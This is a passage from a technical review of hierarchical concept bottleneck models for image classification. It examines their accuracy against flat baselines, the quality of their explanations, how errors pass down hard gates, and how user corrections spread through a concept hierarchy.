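| CF-CBM, coarse level | 79.5 | 64.0 | 77.4 |
| Patches, no concepts | 47.8 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
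| Patches, attributes only | 59.6 | 42.3 | 58.2 |
| CF-CBM, fine level | 73.2 | 57.1 | 78.5 |

Linking the levels raised the fine level's accuracy by about 14 points on birds, 15 on scenes and 20 on ImageNet. These gains are far too large to be due to chance, since the fine level's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.22 points across ten training runs on birds. The coarse level's accuracy changed by less than one point, although it used two to four times as many concepts per image.

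Both levels were less accurate than a linear classifier that used CLIP's vector for the whole photograph and no concepts. The fine level was 8.7 points lower on birds and scenes and 1.0 point lower on ImageNet.

CF-CBM's coarse level also beat LF-CBM, by 4.9 points on birds and 5.4 on ImageNet. But LF-CBM used older ResNet backbones, which are less accurate than CLIP even when neither uses concepts, by 5.2 points on birds and 3.3 on ImageNet. CLIP could therefore explain the whole lead on birds and more than half the lead on ImageNet.

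In the table's bird results, the unlinked attribute model beat a classifier that had the patches' full vectors, 59.6% to 47.8%, even though a bottleneck should lose information. The learned switches probably explain this. Each switch depends on the patch's vector and multiplies a similarity that depends on the same vector, so the model can draw distinctions that a linear classifier can't. Without the switches, the model scored only 39% with the same attributes. The backbone's scores without concepts are therefore not a strict upper limit on a concept model's accuracy.

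### Could the mask give away the class?

Panousis and colleagues attribute the fine level's improvement to context, since the coarse level selects the relevant attributes. But CF-CBM's coarse concepts are the class names, so the improvement may instead occur because the mask that selects the attributes also reveals the correct class. This is an inference from the design, and nobody seems to have tested it.

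On ImageNet, every class has its own attributes. If the coarse level opened only the gate for "Arctic fox", all the non-zero values would come from the Arctic fox's list. The fine classifier could then identify the class from the position of any one of them, regardless of whether the patch showed fur or snow.

The real gates are looser, with about 270 of the 1,000 class names active for an average ImageNet photograph. But a pattern of open and closed gates can still identify a class. Eight yes-or-no values are enough to tell 200 bird species apart, and the model has 200 such values. When Panousis and colleagues plotted the active coarse concepts for several species, each species had its own pattern. Training also encourages informative patterns, because it uses the fine classifier's errors to adjust the coarse gates.

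Their experiment with different patch sizes gives some indirect support for this explanation. They divided the bird photographs into 4, 9, 16, 64 or 256 patches, and the fine level's accuracy stayed between 72.0% and 73.7%. With 256 patches, each covers only 0.4% of the picture and may contain little more than a few feathers, yet each species' final score still comes from a single patch. If the patches supplied most of the evidence, we would expect accuracy to fall as they became this small. But colour alone may be enough to identify many birds, and there are no results for an unlinked model with 256 patches to rule this out.

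A simple control, which requires no retraining, would combine the coarse switches from one photograph with the patches from another. If the switches came from an albatross and the patches from a cardinal, an answer of "albatross" would show that the mask determined the class. A second control would shuffle the attribute lists among the classes and retrain the model. The mask could then reveal the class as easily as before, but "albatross" might open the gates for a cardinal's attributes. Any improvement that remained after the shuffle couldn't come from the meaning of the hierarchy.

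Even if the mask leaks no information, the comparison between linked and unlinked models is uneven, because the linked fine level receives information from the whole photograph through the coarse switches, while the unlinked one receives only patches. A flat model given both the whole photograph and the patches would be a better baseline.

### More concepts or more training?

HIL-CBM is more accurate than LF-CBM, and the additional concepts in its separate coarse list explain little of the difference. When Xie and colleagues gave LF-CBM as many concepts as HIL-CBM's two levels combined, its accuracy rose from 74.31% to 74.39% on birds and from 71.95% to 72.09% on ImageNet. HIL-CBM reached 75.35% on birds and 75.54% on ImageNet. LF-CBM gained little because the sparse classifier uses only a few concepts for each class.

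Xie and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the hierarchy. Their control does rule out the number of concepts, but HIL-CBM also learns from category labels, has two additional losses and goes through a second stage of training. Removing the losses gives a clearer picture of where the improvement comes from:

| Fine-level accuracy | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
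| LF-CBM | 65.1 | 74.3 | 43.7 | 72.0 |
| HIL-CBM without the two losses | 68.8 | 73.9 | 45.4 | 72.0 |
| HIL-CBM | 69.5 | 75.4 | 47.6 | 75.5 |

Without the losses, the two levels train separately, so the fine level is essentially an LF-CBM. On CIFAR-100, this version accounted for 3.7 points of the total 4.4-point gain in accuracy over the published LF-CBM. The hierarchy can't explain those 3.7 points, but a difference in training settings might. On birds and ImageNet, accuracy improved over the LF-CBM only with the losses.

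Most of the gain on ImageNet came with the tree-path loss, which rewards correct labels at both levels. But Xie and colleagues apply this loss in a second training stage, which could improve accuracy by itself. In the first stage, a penalty removes many of the classifier's weights and shrinks the rest. The second stage has no such penalty, so the remaining weights can grow to fit the data better. Giving LF-CBM the same second stage with only the fine labels would separate the two effects.

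HIL-CBM's one-point lead over LF-CBM on birds also depends on how the two losses are weighted. Across the twelve combinations of weights that Xie and colleagues tried, accuracy ranged from 74.8% to 75.4%, so the worst combination would have halved the lead.

HIL-CBM did less well at the coarse level. Xie and colleagues compared it with a baseline that puts a sparse classifier for each level directly on the backbone. On Places365, HIL-CBM chose the right one of nine scene categories 57.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the baseline. It was also slightly behind on birds and ImageNet, and ahead only on CIFAR-100. Letting the classifier use all the coarse concepts didn't help on Places365, where accuracy was 57.5%. The coarse concept list may be the limit, since it has only 99 concepts to describe nine very broad categories.

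On two datasets, looking up the category of HIL-CBM's fine answer gives the right broad category more often than using its coarse classifier. On ImageNet photographs, the looked-up category is right 87.8% of the time and the coarse classifier 81.5%. On birds, the figures are 84.3% and 83.1%.

### Large gains with few concepts

HypCBM's advantage depends on how many concepts the model may use. Uyterlinde and colleagues measured accuracy with a fixed budget of active concepts, since a long explanation is hard for a person to follow. "Peak" is the best accuracy with any number of concepts. CLIP and HyCoCLIP, the hyperbolic backbone, both learned from the same 20 million pairs of images and texts. These are the results for SUN397:

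| Model | 5 concepts | 10 | 20 | 100 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM with CLIP | 45.8 | 53.4 | 61.3 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| LF-CBM with HyCoCLIP | 34.3 | 44.2 | 50.4 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| HypCBM with HyCoCLIP | 49.3 | 58.3 | 65.7 | 71.3 | 72.3 |

With the same backbone and five concepts, HypCBM led by 15 points. At peak, it led by only 0.2 points and still trailed a linear classifier without concepts, which reached 75.9%. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where HypCBM raised accuracy from 15.5% to 34.6% with ten concepts but only from 57.9% to 58.1% at peak. On CIFAR-100, HypCBM still led by 2.7 points at peak.

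Using the same backbone isolates the effect of the activation rule, but it may put LF-CBM at a disadvantage. LF-CBM measures cosine similarity, while HyCoCLIP was trained to arrange its vectors for a different test. On SUN397 with five concepts, LF-CBM scored 45.8% with ordinary CLIP, which reduces HypCBM's lead from 15 points to 3.5. On ImageNet with ten concepts, changing the backbone made almost no difference, so HypCBM's large gain there is more convincing.

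HypCBM's activations are also sparser, which might help when the model can use only a few concepts. To test this, Uyterlinde and colleagues kept only LF-CBM's strongest activations to match HypCBM's sparsity. LF-CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with five concepts fell from 39.7% to 25.0%, so sparsity alone doesn't explain HypCBM's improvement.

The bird photographs were difficult for both models. HypCBM's accuracy peaked at 45.3%, well above the 28.1% that LF-CBM reached with the same backbone, but only 3.5 points above LF-CBM with ordinary CLIP. A linear classifier on HypCBM's backbone reached 58.7%. Uyterlinde and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is poorly suited to birds, because its text vectors may barely distinguish "white undertail covert" from "white undertail feather".

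Building a hierarchy into the backbone can also reduce accuracy. Another baseline was a version of CLIP with additional training on hierarchical relations in flat space. LF-CBM's peak accuracy on SUN397 was 73.2% with this version and 79.0% with standard CLIP, although both had learned from 400 million image-text pairs. With five concepts, accuracy was 26.9% and 40.0%, respectively.

### The same discovered concepts in a flat list

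Hill and colleagues make the most direct comparison between a hierarchy and a flat list. They trained both a HiCEM and a flat CEM using the concepts that Concept Splitting had discovered. The flat CEM lists these concepts beside the original ones.

On birds, the original CEM had an accuracy of 0.76. Adding the discovered concepts to the flat list raised it to 0.79, but arranging them in a hierarchy lowered it to 0.74. The standard deviation across three training runs was 0.01 for all three models. A HiCEM without labels for its sub-concepts scored 0.77, so the hierarchical architecture doesn't always reduce accuracy.

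The five-point difference may be due more to the width of the bottleneck than to the hierarchy. In the flat CEM, the final classifier receives 16 numbers for each concept. In a HiCEM, the children's vectors merge into the parent's, so the classifier receives only 16 numbers for a parent and all its children. Testing a flat CEM with a narrower final input would show how much of the loss comes from this compression.

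Accuracy differed little on the other datasets. HiCEM scored 0.92 on digits and 0.65 on kitchens, compared with 0.93 and 0.66 for the flat CEM with the same concepts, and the two tied on simple shapes and animals. On ImageNet, HiCEM scored 0.78, the original CEM scored 0.79, and a network without concept labels scored 0.77, but Hill and colleagues trained each of these ImageNet models only once.

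High accuracy in a HiCEM doesn't necessarily mean that its named concepts are sufficient for the task. On the digit task, an ordinary CBM scored only 0.23, because knowing whether each digit is greater than 3 isn't enough to add them. The original CEM scored 0.92 with the same labels by passing additional information through its vectors. HiCEM inherits this ability, so the discovered concepts may not be responsible for its own score of 0.92.

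Hill and colleagues report that Deep-HiCEM, which adds a third level, was never more than one point less accurate than HiCEM. On birds, however, accuracy had already fallen from 0.76 with the original CEM to 0.74 with HiCEM, and it fell again to 0.73 with Deep-HiCEM. On the new kitchen scenes, Deep-HiCEM scored 0.58 and HiCEM 0.57, while an ordinary CBM scored 0.60 and a network without concepts 0.63. The differences between the concept models are small compared with the variation between runs, but the additional levels did not close the gap to the network without concepts.

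### When the hierarchy replaces missing data

Nguyen and colleagues compared HCEP, which searches down a concept tree, with a flat search that chooses from the same set of concept vectors. Both methods pass their results to a linear classifier. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tree, because HCEP also keeps several candidate paths at once, while the flat search builds only one set of concepts.

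With the full training data, HCEP and its flat baseline had similar accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. With only a few ImageNet photographs per class, HCEP was more accurate than the flat baseline, a CBM, and a simpler search that picked the nearest category at each level. Nguyen and colleagues explain that HCEP and the flat baseline can estimate a concept's vector by averaging a few images, while a CBM has to learn a classifier for it. They attribute HCEP's lead over the flat baseline to the tree, which excludes implausible combinations of concepts.

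HypCBM's results with limited data fit this explanation. With 1% of the CIFAR-100 training images and a budget of 20 concepts, it scored 43.4%, compared with 30.2% for LF-CBM with ordinary CLIP. With all the training images, its lead shrank from 13.2 points to 5.5. A hierarchy supplies information about how concepts are related, but a model with enough examples can learn much of what it needs without it.

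This could matter in medicine, where labelled images are often scarce. But the tree has to suit the task, and many illnesses fit a single branch less well than photographs of common objects fit WordNet's categories.

### What "without losing accuracy" means

Hill and colleagues write that the additional interpretability "does not come at the cost of accuracy". They are comparing HiCEM with the original CEM, and the largest loss they found is two points, on birds. Their claim therefore means that someone who already uses a flat concept model can add a hierarchy while losing little accuracy. The same is true of CF-CBM's coarse level and HIL-CBM's fine level, but not of CF-CBM's fine level on birds or scenes, where a flat model that sees the whole photograph is more accurate.

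Xie and colleagues say that HIL-CBM explains its answers "without compromising classification accuracy", but the concept-free backbone they compare it with is also restricted to a sparse final layer. On Places365, this restriction reduces the backbone's accuracy from 48.6% to 38.5%, which makes HIL-CBM's 47.6% look like a large improvement. Compared with the unrestricted backbone, HIL-CBM loses between 0.6 and 1.4 points on each of the four datasets, which may be a reasonable loss in exchange for an explanation.

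If a hierarchical model and a flat one have the same number of concepts, "without losing accuracy" would mean that organising the concepts into a hierarchy doesn't lower accuracy. HypCBM meets this standard, and HCEP appears to. HiCEM does not meet it on birds, perhaps because its bottleneck is narrower. For HIL-CBM and CF-CBM, the available controls match the number of concepts but not the training or the information each model receives, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the hierarchy.

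## Does the hierarchy make explanations better?

If a hierarchy leaves accuracy roughly unchanged, the argument for using it depends on whether it improves the explanations. A better explanation might describe the image more correctly, contain fewer contradictions, change less when the image barely changes, or help a person more. Researchers tested the four main models for these qualities in different ways, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

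### Matching human labels

Panousis and colleagues compare the attributes that a model switches on with those that people marked as present. Their measure is the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{11} + M_{10} + M_{01}}$$

Here $M_{11}$ is the number of attributes in both the model's explanation and the annotators' labels, $M_{10}$ the number only in the explanation, and $M_{01}$ the number only in the labels. Suppose a bird's labels are black bill, white belly and red wings, and the explanation lists black bill, white belly, yellow eyes and long tail. Two of the five distinct attributes appear in both, so the index is 0.40.

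Plain matching accuracy also counts every attribute that both leave out as correct. With a list of 312 attributes, the same model would be right about 309 of them, or 99%.

On the bird photographs, CF-CBM had a Jaccard index of 17.6% per image, compared with 9.5% for a flat model that used the same attributes and looked at the whole photograph. CF-CBM's matching accuracy was much higher, at 81.0%, because most attributes are absent from any one photograph and matching accuracy counts each correctly omitted attribute as a match. If 30 of the 312 attributes were present, a model that never reported any would have a matching accuracy of 90% and a Jaccard index of zero. Panousis and colleagues themselves warn that matching accuracy gives a false sense of confidence.

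The number of attributes each model switched on can be estimated from the two scores together. The counts in this table assume 30 attributes are present in every photograph, because a much smaller number wouldn't fit the unlinked patch model's scores. They are approximate because the published scores are averages. The last column shows how many attributes would be correct if the model had picked the same number at random.

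| Model | Matching accuracy | Jaccard index | Attributes on | Correct | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, whole image | 36.2% | 9.5% | 211 | 21 | 20 |
| Patches, not linked | 17.7% | 10.4% | 287 | 30 | 28 |
| CF-CBM | 81.0% | 17.6% | 55 | 13 | 5 |

By this estimate, the flat models switched on most of the attributes on the list and did barely better than chance at picking the right ones. CF-CBM switched on far fewer and did clearly better than chance, but about three in four of the attributes in its explanation (42 of 55) would still be wrong, and it would miss 17 of the 30 that were present.

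The advantage was much smaller for scenes. On the SUN photographs, CF-CBM's index was 16.8% per image, compared with 15.7% for the flat model.

### Copying attributes from the class

CF-CBM had some advantage on the bird images because its gate uses a table of every species' attributes, which the flat models did not have. Panousis and colleagues also scored the models against attributes listed by species instead of by photograph, and CF-CBM's lead was larger, at 32.5% to 17.2%. But these labels appear to be the same information the gate used.

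A much simpler method would do far better on that test. CF-CBM's coarse level identifies the right species in 79.5% of the photographs. A program that copied the predicted species' row from the table would have an index of 100% for each of those photographs, and so an average of at least 79.5%, without looking for a wing or a beak. A good match with the labels is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected the attributes it reports.

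The experiment with different patch sizes raises the same doubt. The index per image stayed between 16.1% and 18.0%, even with 256 patches, which are too small to show some of the 312 attributes. These attributes describe the whole bird, such as a duck-like shape, or compare two parts, such as a bill longer than the head.

Panousis and colleagues draw a different lesson from this experiment. They argue that researchers need to measure explanations separately from classification accuracy, because accuracy hardly changed while the index for attributes listed by species varied from 27.2% to 32.5%. This is sensible, but they give no margins of error for the index, and a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

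### Contradictions between parent and child

Hierarchical consistency doesn't require human labels for each image, only a list of parent–child pairs. Uyterlinde and colleagues calculate it as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{active children whose parent is inactive}}{\text{active children}}$$

The evaluation used 1,503 concept pairs for SUN397 and 829 for ImageNet, and checked them against WordNet. It matched the flat model's sparsity to HypCBM's, because a model that activated every concept would get a perfect score.

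The table shows results for four settings of $\eta$, the factor that widens HypCBM's cones. The last model in each group is the version of CLIP trained further on hierarchical relations, and it learned from 20 times as many image-text pairs as the other two.

| $\eta$ | SUN397: flat | HypCBM | Hierarchy-trained CLIP | ImageNet: flat | HypCBM | Hierarchy-trained CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
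| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

HypCBM stayed ahead of the flat model at every setting, but its consistency on SUN397 fell from 0.84 at the loosest setting to 0.17 at the strictest. At 1.4, the setting Uyterlinde and colleagues chose for classifying these scenes, nearly half of the active child concepts had an inactive parent, so consistency was not guaranteed "by construction".

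Hyperbolic space doesn't seem to be necessary for the improvement either. At the settings used for classification, 1.4 for SUN397 and 1.5 for ImageNet, the hierarchy-trained CLIP was more consistent than HypCBM, although CLIP's larger training set may have helped. But cones make a large difference on a hyperbolic backbone whose training arranged concepts for them. With the backbone unchanged, replacing cosine similarity with cones raised consistency on SUN397 from 0.26 to 0.54 at the 1.4 setting.

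Part of HypCBM's advantage could come from how often its broad concepts are active. If "building" were active in 60% of all photographs regardless of content, it would also be active in about 60% of the photographs where "school" is active, and in about 60% of those where "banana" is active. Both pairs would then have a consistency of about 0.60. Broad concepts have wide cones in HypCBM, so they may be active in many images where they don't belong. Giving both models the same total number of active concepts doesn't prevent this, because more of HypCBM's could be broad. Replacing each parent with an unrelated concept that is active equally often would show how much consistency remains by chance.

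The measure also leaves out much of the explanation, including most of the details that a language model suggested, because only 618 of the 1,935 concepts for SUN397 appear in WordNet.

### Agreement between two answers

HIL-CBM's concepts have no recorded parents, so Xie and colleagues measure whether the model's two class predictions agree. The predictions agreed for 89.6% of bird photographs and 84.4% of ImageNet photographs. Without the tree-path loss and its accompanying joint training, agreement fell to 87.5% and 80.8%, so most of it doesn't depend on linking the classifiers.

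Agreement between the coarse and fine levels gives little information about the concepts behind their answers. The measure would count a success even if the coarse level predicted "dog" from "has four legs" and the fine level predicted "golden retriever" from "a tennis ball". It would also count a success if both levels mistook a tabby for a dog.

Disagreement is more informative, since it shows that at least one level is wrong. On ImageNet, the fine answer gives the right category more often than the coarse one (87.8% of the time compared with 81.5%), even though "dog" is an easier question than "golden retriever". The two disagree in only 15.6% of photographs, so when exactly one has the right category, it is the fine answer at least twice as often as the coarse one. An explanation that moves from general to specific may be easy to follow, but in HIL-CBM it starts with the less reliable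 step.

### Stability when the image is corrupted

A little noise in a photograph shouldn't change a model's reasons for its answer. Uyterlinde and colleagues tested this on CIFAR100-C, a set of CIFAR-100 images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five severity levels. They again used the Jaccard index, this time to compare the concepts active in the clean image with those active in the corrupted one.

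At the mildest level, HypCBM's index averaged 0.3 higher than the flat model's, which fell as low as 0.3 for some types of noise. Even at the most severe level, HypCBM's average stayed above 0.7 and was still about 0.35 higher than the flat model's. Two lists of equal length share about 82% of their concepts at an index of 0.7 and about 52% at 0.35.

This large difference matters to anyone who reads explanations of imperfect photographs. But a model can be stable and uninformative: if it reported "object" and "outdoors" for every picture, its index would be 1. HypCBM removes its most generic concepts, but the remaining broad ones still have wide cones, which an image has to move a long way to leave. Comparing the concepts for pairs of unrelated photographs would provide a baseline. If unrelated photographs shared 70% of their concepts, sharing 82% after corruption would be less impressive.

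Some explanations should also change when an image is severely corrupted. If fog hides a dog's fur, a model that still outputs "black and white fur" is probably relying on something else. HypCBM was more accurate than the flat model on 13 of the 15 types of corruption, which Uyterlinde and colleagues see as evidence that stable concepts and robust predictions are linked. With only two models compared, the accuracy and the stability could equally have separate causes.

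### Looking in the right place

A model may predict a concept correctly while relying on the wrong part of the image. No reported test of any of the four main models compares the location of the evidence for a fine concept with the location of the thing that concept names.

Such a test would be easiest to run on CF-CBM, because it scores fine concepts separately in each patch and can show which patch determined the answer. The test is also necessary, because CF-CBM's indicators respond to whatever helps classification, which may not be the named concept. On the kitchen scenes by Hill and colleagues, researchers could use the ingredient masks to count how many of the patches where CF-CBM activates "onion" contain onion. If an onion occupied two of the 16 patches, choosing patches at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

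HIL-CBM's visual consistency loss can't replace such a test, because it is also low when both levels focus on the sofa instead of the dog. Xie and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that measures how much the two levels' heat maps overlap. Classification accuracy on ImageNet was 73.5% with this version and 75.5% with the squared-difference version. They don't report which version made the model focus on the object more often.

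HypCBM compares each concept with the whole image and doesn't locate the concept within it. Uyterlinde and colleagues inspected the images that activated a concept most strongly, which can reveal an obviously wrong concept. But photographs of kettles usually show kitchens too, so even if all of those images contain kettles, the model may be responding to the kitchen.

Uyterlinde and colleagues offer indirect evidence from the bird data. HypCBM's accuracy peaked at about 150 active concepts and then fell, while the flat models' accuracy kept rising until they used almost all of their concepts. They argue that HypCBM's pattern makes sense, since no bird has nearly all the listed attributes, and that the flat models gain from leakage through many small, irrelevant values. This is plausible, but HypCBM's accuracy may also fall because the additional concepts are wrong more often.

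### Fifty raters and two models

Xie and colleagues asked 50 people recruited through the online platform Prolific to rate explanations by HIL-CBM and the flat LF-CBM for 35 random ImageNet photographs. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how much each explanation helped them understand why the model had chosen the correct class and how strongly they agreed that the explanation was accurate.

HIL-CBM's average rating was 3.39 for understanding and 3.38 for accuracy, compared with 2.85 and 2.84 for LF-CBM. About half of HIL-CBM's ratings for understanding were a 4 or a 5, compared with a third of LF-CBM's.

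Xie and colleagues report no significance test. The published percentages are consistent with 1,750 ratings for each model on each question, which would mean every rater judged every photograph. Ratings by the same person aren't independent. But even counting each rater only once, the difference is about twice its standard error, so chance is not the most likely explanation.

It is less clear what raters preferred about HIL-CBM's explanations. HIL-CBM shows two predictions, each with its own list of concepts, while LF-CBM shows one. HIL-CBM also takes its candidate fine concepts from LF-CBM's list, so the most obvious difference between the explanations is the extra coarse part. Raters may have valued the step from "dog" to "Tibetan Mastiff", the additional text, or the familiar word "dog" in the explanation of a breed they didn't know. To separate these possibilities, researchers could show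 one group HIL-CBM's concepts in two levels and another group the same concepts in a single list.

The raters also could not see how the model reached its answer, so when asked about accuracy, they could judge only whether the concepts fit the photograph. "Has four legs" seems accurate for any standing dog, even if the unit with that name actually responds to grass. Because coarse concepts are true of so many images, they may raise accuracy ratings without helping the user understand the model.

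### Twenty participants and discovered concepts

Hill and colleagues asked 20 people about the sub-concepts that Concept Splitting had found in ImageNet. Participants answered up to 100 questions about whether a sub-concept was an example of its parent or whether an image showed the sub-concept. For comparison, some questions used a random dictionary word or a random image. The table gives the answers as percentages.

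| Question | Yes | They are the same | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the discovered name an example of the parent? | 60.6 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 4.8 |
| Is a random word an example of the parent? | 3.8 | 0.2 | 91.3 | 4.7 |
| Does an image with this label show the sub-concept? | 54.8 | Not offered | 38.7 | 6.5 |
| Does a random image show the sub-concept? | 0.9 | Not offered | 97.9 | 1.2 |

Hill and colleagues report that participants accepted the relation between parent and sub-concept 67.9% of the time. This figure includes the answer "they are the same", but Concept Splitting adds nothing to the hierarchy if it divides "vehicle" and finds "vehicle" again. Participants accepted a real sub-concept 60.6% of the time.

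Both results are far above the comparison groups, and a statistical test confirmed the differences. But random words and images are a weak comparison. If the sub-concept is "ships" and the parent is "vehicle", a random ImageNet photograph will probably show an animal or a household object. Photographs of other vehicles would be a better comparison, because they would show whether the label is specific to ships or fits vehicles in general.

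Participants rejected nearly four in ten of the image labels, although some of these errors may come from the one-word names that CLIP chose. A feature that responds reliably to sails might have been named "ships". The study also tested only images that had the label, so it can't show how many images of ships Concept Splitting missed.

The participants were mostly students and colleagues of the researchers or people at other universities, along with friends and family. Their backgrounds matter little for recognising a ship but would matter for a medical concept. They never saw an explanation of an answer from either a HiCEM or a flat model. The study therefore tests whether people can understand the discovered concepts, not whether arranging them under parents improves an explanation.

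Neither study had participants make a decision, such as predicting what the model would do with a new image or judging whether its answer was right. Asking them to judge the answer would be especially revealing, because plausible details can make a wrong answer more convincing. A rater might give full marks to an explanation that mentions four legs, thick fur and a broad head, and so accept "Tibetan Mastiff" for a photograph of a Newfoundland.

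## What happens when the coarse concept is wrong, and can a person correct it?

If a model misses a mass, a hard gate also removes the spiculated margin, however clearly the image shows it. The gate can also let through details of a mass that the model detected by mistake, which can produce a convincing description of something that doesn't exist.

### How errors travel down the levels

Suppose a model with a hard gate detects 90% of the true cases at each of three levels, such as "lung opacity", "consolidation" and "pneumonia". If its errors are independent, it reports 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the pneumonia cases. With five levels, it would report about 59%.

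Errors are rarely independent, though. A blurred X-ray may hide all three findings at once, and this overlap makes the drop in recall smaller. If the model missed the same 10% of patients at every level, recall would stay at 0.90.

When the coarse and fine detectors' errors are correlated, more false alarms pass the gate. In the earlier example of 10,000 mammograms, the coarse detector reported a mass in 450 images that had none, and the fine detector reported a spiculated margin in 10% of those. However, overlapping tissue that resembles a mass may also seem to have lines radiating from it. If the fine detector fired on 60% of the false masses, the gate would let through 270 false margins instead of 45, and precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.53.

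The explanation would list a mass, an irregular shape and a spiculated margin. These findings seem to confirm one another, but they all come from the same patch of overlapping tissue. The gate also hides evidence against the mistake. For example, if CF-CBM opens the gate for "walrus" and closes the gate for "elephant", the explanation can include whiskers but not the trunk.

HIL-CBM's results let us estimate how a hard gate would affect a real model. On ImageNet, the model's fine answer is in the right category 6.3 percentage points more often than its coarse answer, and the two disagree for 15.6% of photographs. If the model used its coarse answer to mask all classes outside that category, the mask would rule out a fine answer in the right category and force a wrong one in at least 6.3% of photographs. In at most 4.7%, it would rule out a fine answer in the wrong category and make the model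 choose again within the right one. Xie and colleagues were probably right not to build in such a mask.

### Premature closure and misleading scenes

Doctors make a similar mistake, called premature closure, when they stop considering alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, analysed 100 cases of diagnostic error. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of them, and premature closure was the most common single cause. The reviewers knew that each diagnosis had been wrong, which may have made the doctors' reasoning look more careless than it was. The study also included no correct diagnoses, so it can't show how often stopping early does no harm.

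Auerbach, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care*, reviewed 2,428 patients and found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23%. Problems with assessing the patient and with ordering or interpreting tests accounted for the largest shares of these errors. Assessment covers more than premature closure, but the result suggests that how doctors form and revise a diagnosis matters.

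In computer vision, the surrounding scene can cause a model to miss an object in full view. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted objects such as an elephant into ordinary photographs and moved them around. Object detectors missed the elephant in some positions, mislabelled it in others, and sometimes stopped recognising objects elsewhere in the picture. These detectors are now old. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of an unlikely scene, because a pasted object differs from its surroundings in more than meaning.

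Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, can also report objects that are likely in a scene but absent from it. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked these models whether particular objects were in a photograph. One model, InstructBLIP, answered 89% of the questions correctly when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only 72% when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

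A correct coarse concept can also mislead a model. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count. Leading models of early 2025 were right about 17% of the time on average and often gave the count for the original image, though newer models may do better. The models recognised the logo correctly but used that recognition in place of counting the stripes. A hard gate wouldn't prevent this error, because the coarse concept is present.

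### Remedies and what they cost

A soft gate keeps some of the fine evidence, but how much depends on the rule. Multiplying the earlier scores of 0.3 for "mass" and 0.9 for "spiculated margin" would still remove the margin from a list of active concepts. A weaker gate might reduce a child's score by half at most:

$$0.9 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3) = 0.585$$

The margin would now be above the cutoff of 0.5, and a radiologist would see it. But a fine score of 0.99 would pass even if the probability of a mass were only 0.02. Any gate that lets strong evidence for a fine concept override the coarse one will sometimes report a margin without a mass.

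Lowering the threshold for the coarse concept keeps the gate hard but opens it more often. Suppose this raises the coarse detector's sensitivity in the mammogram example from 0.90 to 0.99 and lowers its specificity from 0.95 to 0.70. If the detectors err independently, recall for the margin rises from 0.72 to 0.79, almost the 0.80 it would have without a gate. Precision falls from 0.80 to 0.55, still well above the ungated 0.30. CF-CBM takes this approach with a low threshold of 0.05.

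Evidence can also pass from fine to coarse. In a HiCEM, a child with a probability of 0.9 keeps its parent at 0.45 or higher, so an obvious detail can help the model detect a coarse concept it would otherwise miss. But a falsely detected child can also make the model detect a parent that isn't there. This is especially risky if a concept has many children, because the formula uses the most probable child. If each of ten absent children had an independent 5% chance of a high score, at least one would get a high score in about 40% of images.

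A model can also give only its coarse answer when the fine one is uncertain. HIL-CBM's coarse answers are right more often than its fine ones on all four datasets, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Reporting "dog" instead of a specific breed would avoid some errors, but Xie and colleagues didn't test a rule for when to do this.

Such a rule could use the fine classifier to choose the coarse answer. If the classifier gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.40, "Labrador" 0.35 and "tabby" 0.25, the model could report "dog" with a probability of 0.75. The user wouldn't learn the breed, which may be the only thing they wanted to know. In medicine, a coarse answer such as "a mass, margin unclear" could still lead to a further scan. Stopping at the coarse concept doesn't help when that concept is wrong.

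### Confirming a child, suppressing a parent

These remedies work without a person. When a person corrects a concept, a hierarchy can save effort by extending the correction to related concepts, but the rule for extending it can introduce new errors.

In a HiCEM, a user can correct either a parent concept or a child concept. Correcting a parent works as in a CEM. If the user confirms a child, the model also sets the parent to present, which is logically sound because a kitchen with onions contains vegetables. But Hill and colleagues also set the probabilities of all other positive children to zero, so the parent's vector consists only of the confirmed child's vector.

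This rule suits the handwritten digits, since a 6 can't also be a 5, but not a kitchen with both onions and carrots, where confirming the onions removes the carrots. Confirming the carrots would then remove the onions. The sparse autoencoder in Concept Splitting allows several sub-concepts to be present at once, so the correction rule conflicts with the method that found them.

Rejecting a child sets only that child's probability to zero, but it may also change the parent's. In the earlier example, "contains vegetables" had a probability of 0.85, largely because of the onions. Suppose the next most likely vegetable has a probability of 0.1. If the user rejects "onions" and the model recalculates the parent, "contains vegetables" falls to 0.45. That would be wrong if the user rejected "onions" because the vegetables were leeks.

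Hill and colleagues tested corrections by replacing concept predictions with the datasets' labels. Correcting discovered sub-concepts usually raised accuracy, although some corrections had no effect or lowered it very slightly. On the bird and kitchen datasets, the gain was larger in a HiCEM than in a flat CEM with the same concepts, but on birds the HiCEM's accuracy started five points lower, so it had more errors left to correct. Correcting the original coarse concepts worked equally well in both models.

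HypCBM extends corrections downwards. When a user suppresses "animal", the model also suppresses every concept inside a widened version of the "animal" cone. A child $u_c$ counts as a descendant of the parent $u_p$ if

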